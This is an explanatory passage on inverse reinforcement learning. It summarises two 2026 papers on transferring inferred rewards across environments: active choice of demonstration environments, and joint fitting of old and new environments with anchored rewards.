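Someone who can change the environment can choose which version to use for the next demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this for experts whose demonstrations are expensive but whose environment is easy to change, such as a driver in a simulator. They assume a soft-optimal expert with a known λ and a reward that is linear in known features.

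Their method measures how strongly the expert's policy in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward. An environment is informative if its policy responds to changes that could not be detected from earlier demonstrations. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the method repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new information. In the two-button example, after demonstrations with the original buttons, it would choose the switched buttons over the 60% buttons.

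Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the greatest loss in any available environment is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have an additional loss that no amount of data can remove, because its optimal policy may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

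One experiment generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The environments in an "even" set all differ from each other to a similar degree, while some in an "uneven" set are much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, the experiment tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the greatest loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

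| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the set of environments was even, most of the benefit came from using several of them, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more when the set was uneven. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse.

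The last two rows count against the idea that a reward transfers better than a policy, because copying the expert's actions from one environment led to a smaller loss than learning a reward there. The reward could depend on both state and action, so one environment left much of it undetermined. The values fitted for the undetermined parts may have added more loss than copying the actions did by ignoring the change of dynamics.

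In another experiment, the method chose from 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other cells. Disconnecting the buttons in the two-state example works similarly. The expert then presses "go 1" only if it likes pressing it, so the log odds are just c.

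An observer who sees only states learns nothing from disconnected buttons, because the recorded states do not depend on which one the expert presses. The blocked maze is still informative because different moves lead to different cells. Villin and colleagues recorded the expert's actions, but their method takes only the average features of each trajectory from the demonstrations. If the reward features depend only on the state, the method can run on state-only records without modification.

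### Fitting the old and new environments together

The usual way to transfer a reward is to estimate it in the old environment, then treat it as correct when training an agent in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this two-stage approach with one that fits both environments together. The paper uses a fixed dataset from each environment, and the new environment may differ in its dynamics, discount factor or entropy weight.

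In the two-stage approach, any error in the old environment's value equations carries over directly into the new agent's reward. The joint approach attaches multipliers to the value equations of both environments and solves everything at once. The multipliers on the old equations reflect how errors there would affect values in the new environment, which cancels the direct effect of a small error to first order. Sampling error in the two datasets still affects both approaches.

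To keep the multipliers bounded in the joint approach, the theory requires the old dataset to cover the states and actions that the new optimal policy will use. Hao and colleagues report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator support their comparison. Their method also requires the expert's policy, so an observer without recorded actions would first have to infer it, for example from ordered states when the actions' effects are linearly independent.

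With unlimited data, both approaches lead to the same reward, so fitting the environments together doesn't resolve the ambiguity in IRL. Hao and colleagues resolve it with an anchor, an assumption about the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1), the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1, and the observer assumes that "go 0" earns nothing in either state. Then the only reward that fits is 0.3 for pressing "go 1". After the buttons are switched, an agent with this reward still prefers "go 1", which now usually leads to state 0.
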